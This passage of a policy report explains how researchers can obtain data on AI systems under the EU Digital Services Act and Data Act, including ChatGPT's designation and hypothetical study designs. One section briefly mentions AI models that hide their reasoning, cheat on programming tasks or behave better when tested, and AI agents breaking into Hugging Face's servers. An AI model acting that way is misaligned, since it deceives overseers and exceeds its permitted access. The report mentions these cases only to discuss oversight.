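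Two of the applicants had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, and their security plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders. Goanta and Iamnitchi now think this experience misled them. A grant application is mostly a conversation among academics, they write, while an Article 40 applicant asks an authority for a legal decision that someone may challenge in court. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because they filed in the Netherlands, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the whole procedure.

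They advise researchers to treat the application as their university's, with one researcher leading it. That means involving the data protection officer, information security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start, though few academics can easily reach all of them. A team from two universities also needs a common security standard, a contract between the universities and an agreement on who is liable if data leaks.

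Goanta and Iamnitchi concede that they applied too early. Much of the official guidance did not exist yet. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of the Irish guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal. They also admit that they applied partly to see how the process worked. They now warn that incomplete applications take up space in a long queue and waste the time of regulators with few staff. But someone had to apply first, and their published account gives later applicants information they lacked.

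### From approval to data

If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the study, it would have sent TikTok a reasoned request, an order that sets when access starts and ends and what form it takes. The coordinator may consult independent experts before issuing the order and must publish an overview on the portal, including the research topic, the company and the data requested.

The company can then ask for changes on two grounds: that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service or for confidential information, especially trade secrets. The European Commission explains in the preamble that commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify a more protected form of access.

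If the company disagrees with the coordinator's decision on the changes, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline mediation or invite the researcher to join it. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the company is established | 80 working days from submission, unless extended |
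| Ask for changes | Company | 15 days from receiving the reasoned request |
| Decide on the changes | Same coordinator | 15 days, under Article 40(6) of the Act |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days from that decision |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and company | 20 working days from the request for mediation |
| Complete the mediation | Mediator and parties | At most 40 working days |
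| Open the data | Company | The date in the reasoned request |
| Confirm that access has begun or ended | Company | 3 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the steps up to the end of mediation would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days. That is a little over 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays or extensions. An auditor who wanted to examine an AI feature released in January might first see data in September, by which time the company could have replaced the model several times. The delay matters less if the company keeps old logs and changelogs, since the auditor can request data from before the application.

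The company may go to court at any stage of the mediation, though a lawsuit would take longer. The Irish law firm Matheson, which held a webinar on the procedure for its clients, writes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company may need to appeal against the reasoned request itself if it believes the researcher is entitled to no data at all. It would have to do so under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly.

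The coordinator chooses the form of access case by case. The company may send the data to the researchers through an interface, or the researchers may have to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they cannot remove the data. The company or a third party can run this system, and whoever runs it must document that they keep access logs, give each researcher an individual login and provide enough computing power for the project.

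Under the internal route, a company cannot impose requirements for storing, refreshing or deleting data, or limits on standard analytical software, if these may hinder the research, unless the reasoned request mentions them. It must also supply whatever researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. These rules would prevent some of the problems researchers have had with public-data tools, such as TikTok's refresh requirement.

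According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues not covered by the application, and they may not use it for a second project. Adding a team member or extending the access period requires a new application. The regulator can withdraw access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

The limits on sharing make the results hard to check. A reviewer can read the method and the aggregate figures but can't rerun the analysis, and another team wanting to replicate it must apply for the same data itself. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review and publication. Without them, academics whose careers depend on journal articles have less reason to go through the procedure.

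### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. The topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that Victor Alamercery, who handles cases in the Commission's Digital Services Act team, said no researcher had yet obtained access but the process was improving as guidance and peer support developed.

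No application had been approved by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk. By then the normal 80 working days had passed even for applications filed on the day of the May count, so coordinators must have refused, returned or delayed all 49, except any that applicants withdrew. There seems to be no public breakdown of these outcomes. No approval, further refusal or court case appears to have become public between mid-September and early December.

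The figures could reflect either poor applications or too high a standard. Weller said that coordinators review each application very closely and go through several rounds with the researchers before considering approval. These rounds may let later applicants correct mistakes such as the Dutch team's untranslated documents, but they also suggest that the 80-day limit is hard to meet.

Staffing is more likely to be a bottleneck than the law itself. Coimisiún na Meán decides on applications for data from most of the large platforms and must monitor researchers after approving them. Home coordinators are also under pressure. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's coordinator, has taken on work under several digital laws, but the government plans no new posts for its work on services and platforms. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reports this and describes the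 gap between the agency's staff and its calculated needs as huge. Slovenia's coordinator scheduled a session on data access for researchers on 2 December 2026, more than a year after applications opened (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

The Commission is responsible for enforcing the companies' duty to hand over internal data, but no coordinator has yet issued a reasoned request that a company could refuse. The Commission's fine against X concerned public data. It is therefore still unknown how companies will respond to an order for internal data, including data from AI services such as ChatGPT, which the Commission has newly designated as a search engine.

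### What counts as "data"

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines "data", although both define many other terms. Annabell calls "data" a floating signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning competing groups try to fix. She argues that the missing definition favours the platforms, which can narrow the word to prepared, anonymised tables of numbers. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences may also need documents, images or descriptions of how a company makes decisions.

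Her evidence includes ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft delegated act in late 2024, which covered 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only quantitative raw datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to record information they do not already log. It also questioned whether researchers were competent to handle the data they received.

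According to Bruns's notes, platforms also warned that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would be careless with them. Weller replied, as critics had to X, that the companies sell such data themselves. Researchers asked for both historical and real-time data, automated access and the results of A/B tests.

The final text gave the researchers much of what they wanted. It explicitly mentions A/B tests, and its examples go well beyond tables of likes and views. Coimisiún na Meán also accepts requests for any type of data that meets the legal conditions. The companies' narrow definitions have therefore not become the official reading. But the examples are in the preamble, which guides interpretation without creating duties, and no court has yet ruled on what "data" covers.

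The Dutch application shows why the definition matters. Records of reshared videos are data on almost any reading, but TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines are written instructions. If Amazon's and Booking.com's definition prevailed, an auditor could count the posts a platform removed but could not see the rules its moderators followed. Neither of the two grounds for requesting changes covers the objection that something is not "data", so a company would probably have to go to court to rely on it.

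Meta's point about new data has more support in the final text, because the preamble lists the non-existence of requested data as a possible reason for changing a request. This could limit audits of AI systems in particular. If a company does not record which version of a model produced each answer, a reasoned request can't recover that information, and the delegated act does not expressly require the company to start recording it.

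### The case for strict vetting and the case against

The European Commission presented the delegated act as a way to open data for research with adequate safeguards against abuse. One reason for caution is that a record of everything a person watched can reveal an illness, a sexual orientation or a political conviction, and the person never agreed to share it with a university. Research access can also go wrong, as it did when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data through an academic's app. A coordinator that approves a weak application also risks losing in court, and an early defeat could set back later applicants.

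Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of this. They consider research on Europe's systemic risks the most sensitive work possible with social media data, and write that as citizens they would be disappointed if it lacked strict safeguards. They object mainly on practical grounds. The burden of proof is far higher than academics are used to, and universities do not yet have the staff or standard contracts to meet it.

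Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* is harsher, describing the access framework as kept alive only by hope. When the Commission published the delegated act, Marsh welcomed it on behalf of AlgorithmWatch in *New Data Access rules are here* as a long-awaited step, but warned that only use would show whether it worked. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, by contrast, asked whether coordinators had sufficient means to reject applications, though on the evidence so far they have had no difficulty withholding approval.

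In *Moving targets, moving politics*, De Vreese and Tromble interpret slow platforms, opaque procedures and legal resistance as signs that binding rules have begun to affect entrenched power, and they reject the conclusion that the law has failed. They urge researchers to keep going instead of asking for a new design. They may be right about the platforms, but their interpretation does not explain the delays so far. No coordinator appears to have issued a reasoned request, so applicants have been held up at the vetting stage, before a company could formally object.

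Regulators could reduce some of the delay without lowering the standard. They can demand proof of affiliation and still tell an applicant to translate an employment contract, and they can require a narrow request while pressing companies to publish better catalogues. Coordinators could also publish anonymised refusals. The delegated act requires them to publish an overview of each request they approve but to explain a refusal only to the applicant, so other researchers learn about refusals only if applicants choose to describe them. Researchers preparing an application have official guidance to work from but no approved example.

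## ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews under the Digital Services Act

On 29 October 2025, the day the detailed rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first applications for internal data. It asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the links in Google Search. The Digital Services Act covers these summaries because they are part of Google Search, which is a designated service.

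AlgorithmWatch hypothesises that people read Google's AI Overview and do not open the websites behind it. If so, news sites would lose readers and income, and some could no longer afford to produce reliable information. Under the Act, damage to media pluralism is a systemic risk. According to its press release, the organisation therefore asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page and read the AI Overview.

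Public figures do not show how often AI Overviews lead people to click through to websites. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites an estimate by a network of digital marketing companies that 58% of Google searches end without a visit to any link. But Google already answered many queries, such as those about the weather, on its own page before AI Overviews existed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the summaries. Google's head of Search, Nick Fox, said in July 2026 that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its search chatbot, send websites billions of clicks a week, according to Anicca's *Weekly update search marketing* (2026). That claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries Google showed. Three billion clicks would be a rate of 30% if it showed ten billion summaries, but only 3% if it showed a hundred billion.

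Even the counts that AlgorithmWatch requested might not show whether the summaries reduce clicks. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, where few people would click on anything even without a summary. An A/B test in which Google withheld the summary from randomly chosen users would be much better evidence, and researchers can request the results of any such tests Google has run.

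Changes to AI Overviews are just as hard to explain from outside. Google had said that they would not appear for news or politics. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that its searches about the German government in September 2025 easily produced them, and that several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Political summaries were rarer in later tests, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google had reacted to a complaint that it and German media groups had filed with the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's coordinator, or had changed the feature for another reason. According to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*, Google submitted a risk assessment of AI Overviews to the Commission before their EU launch, but AlgorithmWatch complained that the details remained secret.

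Published accounts disagree about what became of the request. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews. But according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller, coordinators had still not approved any application for internal data twelve days later. Weller's account is more reliable, because Vermeulen and Lemoine support theirs only with a link to the October 2025 press release in which AlgorithmWatch announced that it was making the request.

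AlgorithmWatch had applied for access through the German coordinator but had not received it. The Irish regulator makes the final decision because Google has its EU seat in Ireland. The normal time limit ran out in late February 2026. No decision appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the regulators extended the deadline, returned the application or refused it.

This was the organisation's second attempt to study AI through Article 40(4). It had asked for data about chatbots on 17 February 2024, before that year's European Parliament elections, but the detailed rules did not arrive until 20 months later, long after the vote.

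Google's competitors may get search data sooner than researchers do. Under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that can search the web. The European Commission adopted detailed measures for this on 16 July 2026, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The law is meant to help rivals compete, and a university that wants to study AI Overviews would not qualify for the data.

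### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had placed an AI chatbot under the Act's strictest tier. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. The previous figure, published in October 2025, was already well above the threshold at 120.4 million, so the harder question was whether ChatGPT is a search engine.

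Under Article 3(j) of the Act, a service is a search engine if people can enter a query on any subject, the search can in principle extend to every website, and the results come back "in any format". ChatGPT did not fit this definition when it could only answer from what its model had learned in training. It now also searches the web, and users no longer need to select a search mode. It searches automatically when a question appears to require current information and answers with links to its sources (Olaizola Rosenblat, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, 2026). The Commission called the combination a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI did not contest the description.

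Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting professor at Católica University in Porto, objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. In Inside Telecom's *Europe's Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*, he distinguishes tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers, even if those answers began with a search. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues the opposite, that the Act should apply according to what a service does for its users. The words "in any format" support this reading, since they do not require a list of links. But they support it only where ChatGPT has searched for something, so much of Barata's objection still applies to its other answers.

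OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, paying for a yearly audit and giving researchers access to data. The Irish regulator is also responsible for OpenAI. If it keeps to its normal time limit, a team that applies for internal data in the first week of January could expect a decision around the end of April.

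The public-data route will probably yield little about ChatGPT, because most of what it writes appears only in one person's account. On X, researchers could count Grok's images because Grok had posted them publicly. ChatGPT's advertising may be the main exception. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026 and will have to publish an archive of them. Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which they want their ads to appear. If the archive included these hints, anyone could check whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about, for example, symptoms of an illness. Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may object to including them, because the Act requires disclosure of how ads target groups of people, while the hints describe conversations. She wants the Commission to settle the point in guidelines.

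### Whether ordinary chat is a "related system"

Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, for example to get advice, write essays or talk about their problems. Under Article 34(1), OpenAI must assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and its "related systems", including algorithmic ones. Researchers' access to data about conversations without a search may depend on whether ordinary chat counts as a related system.

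The case for including ChatGPT's chat function is that the same model writes answers with and without a web search, in the same window, and the user does not control which kind comes next. Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a medicine and ChatGPT searches the web. The person then asks whether to stop taking it, and ChatGPT replies without searching. On a narrow reading, the Act would cover the first answer but not the second, although the second depends on the first and could do more harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who have argued since 2023 that the Act can cover ChatGPT, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The Commission's announcement is weak evidence for including chat. It mentions risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, which arise more obviously in chat than in search, but the same list applies to Reddit and Roblox.

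The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which may not bring the rest of the chatbot under the same rules. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, even though both are in one app. If sharing an app were enough to make something a related system, that distinction would mean little. The Act regulates intermediaries, which are companies that transmit, store or help people find information supplied by others. A chatbot that answers from its training produces its own text, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover those answers at all.

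Snapchat differs from ChatGPT in a way that weakens the comparison for OpenAI. Snapchat's users write their own private messages and know when they are sending one, whereas in ChatGPT one model generates every reply and determines when to search. The argument for coverage is therefore strong when a conversation mixes search and chat, and weaker when it involves no search.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which reading it accepts. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company's published EU user figures cover only ChatGPT's use in search. That fits the narrow reading, but how a company counts its users does not determine which risks it must assess.

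Researchers would still have some options if the narrow reading prevailed. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that a model's training and design affect how it selects, ranks and cites sources, so the Act would allow some scrutiny of the model itself. A decision not to search is also arguably part of the search function. An auditor could ask how often ChatGPT answered questions about voting dates from memory when it should have searched. Answering that would require records of conversations without a search.

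OpenAI will have to take a position in its first risk assessment, but the Act lets companies wait to publish the assessment until three months after they receive their yearly audit report. If OpenAI uses all the time allowed, the assessment could appear as late as spring 2028. A researcher who asks for chat data could force an earlier answer from the Irish regulator or a court.

### A model request: conversations about self-harm

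In a hypothetical application, psychiatrists and computer scientists at a European university want to know how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to people who mention suicide or self-harm, whether its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and whether a particular update made these problems worse.

The request would rest on Article 34(1)(d), which covers serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, as well as harm to minors and public health. The team could also say it wants to assess OpenAI's measures against this risk, which Article 40(4) also allows. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google added two risks to its risk assessment for 2026: people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This supports the general concern, though not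 any particular claim about ChatGPT.

The team would need to describe the data closely enough for the regulator to judge whether each part is necessary:

| Data | What the request would name | What the team could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | A random sample of conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm in the months before and after the update, with names removed | How often answers were harmful, and how far into the conversation |
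| Details of each conversation | Model version, use of web search and memory, whether the user was a minor, which safeguards were triggered | Whether failures are concentrated in one version, age group or setting |
| Exposure data | Weekly totals of all conversations and of flagged ones, by model version | How common the problem is |
| Internal tests | Results of self-harm tests for each release, A/B tests of safeguards, error rates of the flagging system | What OpenAI had measured and how many cases its systems miss |
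| Version records | Dated changes to the model, its standing instructions and its filters, with the share of users affected | Which change came before a rise in failures |

The sample could be fairly small. If the update raised the share of harmful answers from 1% to 2% of flagged conversations, about 2,300 conversations from each version would give the team an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A request for about 5,000 conversations is much easier to defend as proportionate than a request for every conversation in a year.

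Flagged conversations would not include the cases the flagging system misses, and a random sample of unflagged conversations would contain few of them. If one conversation in a thousand concerns self-harm and the system catches 90% of those, only about one in ten thousand unflagged conversations is a missed case, so the team might read 10,000 to find one. The team should therefore also ask for conversations that scored just below the system's threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common.

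The application could fail first on scope. People in distress often talk to ChatGPT without asking for anything that needs a web search. If ordinary chat is not a related system, OpenAI could argue that most of the sample falls outside the designated service. As a fallback, the team could separately request conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web at least once. That request would be less likely to fail on scope, but the results would be less representative, since a person looking up a helpline differs from one who has been confiding in a chatbot for weeks.

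Privacy is probably the largest obstacle to approval. Statements about suicidal thoughts are health data, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal information, and removing names does not make a long confession anonymous. Coimisiún na Meán recommends that applicants formally assess the risks to the people whose data they request, even where the law does not clearly require it. OpenAI may need to make a similar assessment. Such an assessment is likely to be mandatory when a designated service identifies systemic risks, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September.

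The researchers could reduce the danger by working in a secure environment run by OpenAI or a third party. Their own software could classify the 5,000 conversations there, and two trained clinicians could read a few hundred to check its accuracy. Only totals would leave the system. The Dutch team's TikTok request failed partly on security grounds, and records of suicidal conversations would need at least as much care.

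Some of the data may not exist, because OpenAI may have deleted conversations that users erased and may not have recorded which safeguards were active at a given time. OpenAI could also object that disclosing its flagging thresholds would help people evade the safeguards, or that its internal tests are trade secrets. The team should therefore explain why it needs each item, so that the rest of the request still holds if one item is unavailable or refused.

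Even with complete logs, the team could not determine how many people ChatGPT harmed, because the logs end when the user stops typing. A person who stops replying may have found help, lost interest or come to harm. The team could use the logs to measure how the system behaved and whether an update changed it, but linking that behaviour to injuries or deaths would require medical records or a separate study of users.

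### Which other assistants the Act reaches

ChatGPT is still the only standalone AI assistant known to have been designated, but several others are built into designated services. The Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the Act this way. A Commission source later told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

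| AI system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search | Covered as part of a designated search engine |
| Grok on X | Covered as part of a designated platform |
| ChatGPT when it searches the web | Designated, with the additional duties due by January 2027 |
| ChatGPT when it does not search | Disputed |
| Separate assistants such as Claude or Google's Gemini app | Not designated, but could qualify if their web search had enough EU users |
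| A companion chatbot with no web search | Probably outside, unless it also hosts content that users share with the public |
| A bank's chatbot built on a model rented through an API | Outside |

The threshold depends on figures that the companies themselves declare. If an assistant searches automatically for only some queries, the company must decide whom to count as a search user, and a narrow method could keep a popular assistant below 45 million. The number of users is also sometimes a poor measure of danger. A companion app with two million lonely teenagers might deserve more attention than a search assistant with fifty million occasional users, but the law would give researchers no right to the app's data.

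Being covered by the Act also does not ensure that a company examines its own AI closely. The Commission is investigating X over sexualised images made with Grok. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged in its risk assessment for 2026 that AI features can make such images cheaper to produce, but discussed the images mostly as material that people make elsewhere. Internal data on Grok's refusals and safeguards would let a vetted researcher check X's account.

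### AI safety questions outside the Act

Researchers can fairly easily connect election misinformation, discrimination or harm to teenagers to the Act's list of systemic risks, but dangerous capabilities are harder to place. The list includes public security and public health, so a researcher might obtain records of how ChatGPT responds when people ask for help making a biological weapon. But developers often measure how dangerous a model could be by testing a version without safeguards, which the public cannot use. A researcher could argue that those results are needed to judge whether ChatGPT's safeguards are strong enough. This argument is reasonable, since Article 40(4) covers research into a company's protective measures, but no coordinator is known to have ruled on it.

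Other safety questions have no obvious place on the list, such as whether a model hides its reasoning, cheats on programming tasks or behaves better when it recognises a test. These tendencies could lead to serious harm later, but Article 34 concerns the effects of a service in the EU. An applicant would have to link them to a present or foreseeable harm, for example by showing that a model which passes OpenAI's self-harm tests behaves differently with real users.

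The Act does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because they are not a service to the public. Article 40 would therefore not have helped anyone investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Once a model is released in ChatGPT, a researcher could ask for the tests OpenAI ran on it beforehand, since these may explain how the public version behaves, but it would be too late to influence the decision to release it.

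Most business use also falls outside the Act. When a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API, the bank's customers are not using ChatGPT, and the bank is not a designated service. If a large online marketplace used the same model to advise its shoppers, the Act would cover that feature. But a researcher's data request would go to the marketplace, which might have the conversations but not the developer's safety tests. The marketplace could then ask the coordinator to change the request because it has no access to those tests.

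The Act does not define "data", so its wording does not exclude model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. However, a request for them seems very unlikely to be approved, because an applicant would have to show why supervised queries to the model were not enough, and a leak of the weights could not be reversed. Some developers publish their weights, and researchers can study those without using the Act. But when people run these models on their own computers, there may be no designated service that holds records of what the models did.

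## The Data Act: access through the owners of connected products

Researchers can use the Data Act to get data about AI systems inside machines, such as the software that steers a car, doses insulin or guides a warehouse robot. The Digital Services Act does not apply to this software. Under the Data Act, however, researchers depend on the machines' owners and renters to request the data.

### Who may ask and who may receive

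The right belongs to the "user". The Data Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a user as a person or organisation that owns a connected product, has a temporary contractual right to use it, or receives a related service. A related service is a digital service, including software, that the product needs for one of its functions or that later adds to or changes those functions. A product can have several users, such as a leasing company and its customer.

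Under Article 4, users can obtain the data free of charge. Under Article 5, they can have the data holder send it to a third party in the EU, which may be a research organisation or a nonprofit. Either way, the data holder must supply the data without undue delay, in a machine-readable format and at the same quality that it has itself. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must also supply the data continuously and in real time.

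Requesting data under the Data Act is much simpler than being vetted as a researcher under the Digital Services Act. The preamble expects users to make a simple request, which the company's system fulfils automatically without prior review. The company may check that the person asking is a user, but it may request only the information needed for that check. Contract terms that remove the right of access do not bind the user, although the two sides may agree to restrict data sharing where it would seriously endanger people's safety.

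A university that receives data under Article 5 may use them only for the purposes it has agreed with each owner. It must delete them when it no longer needs them, unless the owner has agreed that it may keep the non-personal part. It needs a contract with the owner before it passes the data to another team. It may not give them to a "gatekeeper", one of the very large technology companies regulated under the Digital Markets Act, though it may store them in a gatekeeper's cloud. Researchers can prepare for these restrictions by covering peer review and replication in the consent form, an option that vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act do not have.

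Recipients may not use non-personal data to derive insights about the data holder's "economic situation, assets and production methods". A manufacturer could use this restriction against auditors by arguing that its driving software is an asset and that an audit derives insights about it. The context suggests a narrower meaning, since the same clause protects companies from competitors and, under the preamble, reverse engineering can be lawful. But the Act contains no express exception for safety research.

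### Which data count

The Act covers "readily available" data, which the company already obtains from the product or could obtain without disproportionate effort. These include raw data, such as a sensor's signal, and pre-processed data, which software has cleaned or converted into a usable form, such as speed in kilometres per hour. The Act excludes information that a company infers or derives from those data, typically with complex proprietary algorithms. Legislators wanted to give access to the measurements while protecting companies' investment in analysing them.

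The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) applies this distinction to cars. Its main test is whether the processing creates new information or only describes the state of the vehicle more clearly. Average fuel consumption is within scope because it is simple arithmetic on fuel flow and speed. Object detection is outside because the system combines data from several sensors to infer something new, such as the presence of a cyclist. Predictions are usually outside too. The guidance does not bind the courts, and the Commission warns against extending it automatically to other industries.

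The exclusion removes much of what an auditor of an AI system would want. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty motorway. The camera image and the radar signal are raw data, so they are within scope, as is the drop in speed that follows. The software's classification of a shadow as a lorry, its prediction of a collision and its command to brake are inferred data, so they are excluded. With enough raw data, an auditor could establish that the car braked for no good reason, but not what the software had misclassified as an obstacle.

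Auditors can infer part of the software's decision from its physical effects. If brake pressure rises while the driver's foot is off the pedal, the software probably braked. Brake pressure and signals from the driver's controls both count as raw data, so the guidance doesn't exclude the data needed for this comparison.

The guidance also seems to contradict itself in a way that could help researchers. It lists raw messages from the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's computers, as in scope and driver-assistance commands as out of scope, but in many cars those commands travel over the CAN bus. Regulators or courts would have to decide which classification takes priority.

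For other products, researchers can rely only on the Act's general wording. The owner of an automated insulin pump could probably obtain the glucose readings and a record of the doses delivered, but not the pump's forecast of glucose levels half an hour ahead.

The Act does not require manufacturers to record anything. If a car processes a camera image and immediately deletes it, the owner has nothing to request, even though the image was raw data. The manufacturer's design choices therefore largely determine what an auditor can get. Companies also do not have to keep data indefinitely, so an owner who asks two years after an accident may be too late. Small manufacturers, generally those with fewer than 50 employees, are exempt unless they have ties to a larger company or work for one as a subcontractor, so the Act would not give auditors access to data from many robotics start-ups.

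### Voice assistants, chatbots and robotaxis

The Data Act covers virtual assistants only in their interactions with a connected product or related service. A driver who tells the car's voice assistant to lower the temperature creates data that the driver can later request. If the driver asks the same assistant whether a chest pain is serious, the Act does not cover the exchange, though a bad answer could do far more harm than a wrong temperature setting.

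Smart speakers are a harder case because the speaker is itself a connected product. Its owner could argue that every spoken question is a use of the product. The manufacturer could reply that the Act excludes content, such as text and audio, as well as assistant data unrelated to operating a device.

A chatbot that people use in a browser is generally outside the Act, because it is not a device and no device needs it to work. Its users can request their own personal data under data protection law, which the Data Act leaves intact, and may give copies to researchers. But they have no right to the company's version records or usage totals.

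Researchers may also be unable to use the Act to get data from robotaxis, which are among the most automated vehicles on the road. Passengers neither own nor rent the car, and a developer that runs its own fleet is both the user and the data holder, so nobody outside the company can make a request. If a city's transport operator leased the vehicles, it would be a user and could have the whole fleet's data sent to a university. The Act does not cover prototypes, whoever operates them.

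### A model study: 500 cars with driver assistance

In a hypothetical study, a university wants to know how often cars brake for no reason while adaptive cruise control is on, and whether a software update makes this more common. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. The university recruits 500 owners of the same model. If it recruited owners of cars from ten manufacturers instead, it would deal with ten data holders and ten data formats, and might have only 50 cars from each manufacturer.

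The researchers can find out in advance roughly what the cars record. Before a sale, the seller must tell the buyer what types of data the car can generate, in what format and volume, whether the car can store the data on board or on a server, and, where applicable, for how long. A volunteer who bought the car recently can pass this information on to the researchers. The information serves some of the same purpose as the catalogues that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act.

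Each owner signs an agreement on the purpose and length of the study and authorises the university to make the request. The manufacturer checks the 500 names against its customer accounts and sends the data, most likely from servers that already receive it from the cars. If other people drive the car, the university also needs a legal basis for using their personal data. The manufacturer may withhold some data to protect trade secrets or security.

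| Data | Likely result of the request | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration, location, odometer | Within scope | Finding sudden braking and measuring distance |
| Whether cruise control was on | Within scope | Counting kilometres driven with assistance |
| Brake pressure, pedal and steering signals | Within scope, but the car may not keep or send them | Telling the driver's actions from the software's |
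| Raw camera, radar and lidar data | Within scope, but the car may delete them at once | Checking whether there was a real obstacle |
| Detected objects, predicted paths, risk assessments | Outside scope | Explaining why the car braked |
| Braking and steering commands | Outside scope, except perhaps as raw CAN messages | Confirming that the software braked |
| Software version | Not mentioned in the guidance | Comparing the car before and after the update |

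The lack of camera footage would probably limit the research most, because the university needs footage to tell a false alarm from a sensible reaction to a deer. The manufacturer could object to the effort of sending it. If a car has eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second, an hour of driving generates 18 gigabytes. The objection would be weaker for short clips that the car already uploads to the company's servers after hard braking. Without any footage, the researchers could look for places where several cars braked on an open road, such as under the same bridge.

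The university also gets data only as often as the manufacturer does. If a car reports its speed once a minute, a braking event that lasts two seconds has about a 3% chance of coinciding with a reading. With a reading every ten seconds, the chance is 20%. The researchers should therefore ask about the reporting interval before they recruit anyone.

They could argue that the software version is part of the metadata the Act requires companies to supply so that the other data can be interpreted. Even if that argument fails, owners can photograph the version number on the car's screen after each update.

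In return, the university would obtain exposure data, which audits of AI systems often lack. The odometer and the cruise control status together give the distance driven with assistance on. If each car drove 12,000 kilometres a year, a third of it with cruise control on, the study would cover 2 million assisted kilometres. If false braking happened once every 5,000 kilometres, the researchers would expect about 400 events. With an update halfway through the year, they would have a good chance of detecting an increase of about 30% in the rate of false braking. The increase would need to be somewhat larger if a few cars accounted for most of the events.

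The sample would be far too small to study injuries. Even if no one was hurt in those 2 million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one injury crash every 670,000 kilometres, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

The owners pay nothing for the transfer, but the manufacturer may charge the university. For a nonprofit research organisation without links to larger companies, the charge may cover only the direct cost of supplying the data, such as formatting and transmission, with no profit margin. The manufacturer must show how it calculated the amount. At an invented price of €3 per car per month, a year of data would cost €18,000. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, they can go to a certified dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. Its decision binds them only if both agreed to that beforehand.

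The university could avoid the charge by asking the owners to download their data under Article 4 and pass on the files. As the Act is worded, the university would also avoid some of the restrictions on third parties, since those apply to data received under Article 5. However, 500 people would have to remember to download files throughout the year, and the researchers would find it harder to check that the files were complete.

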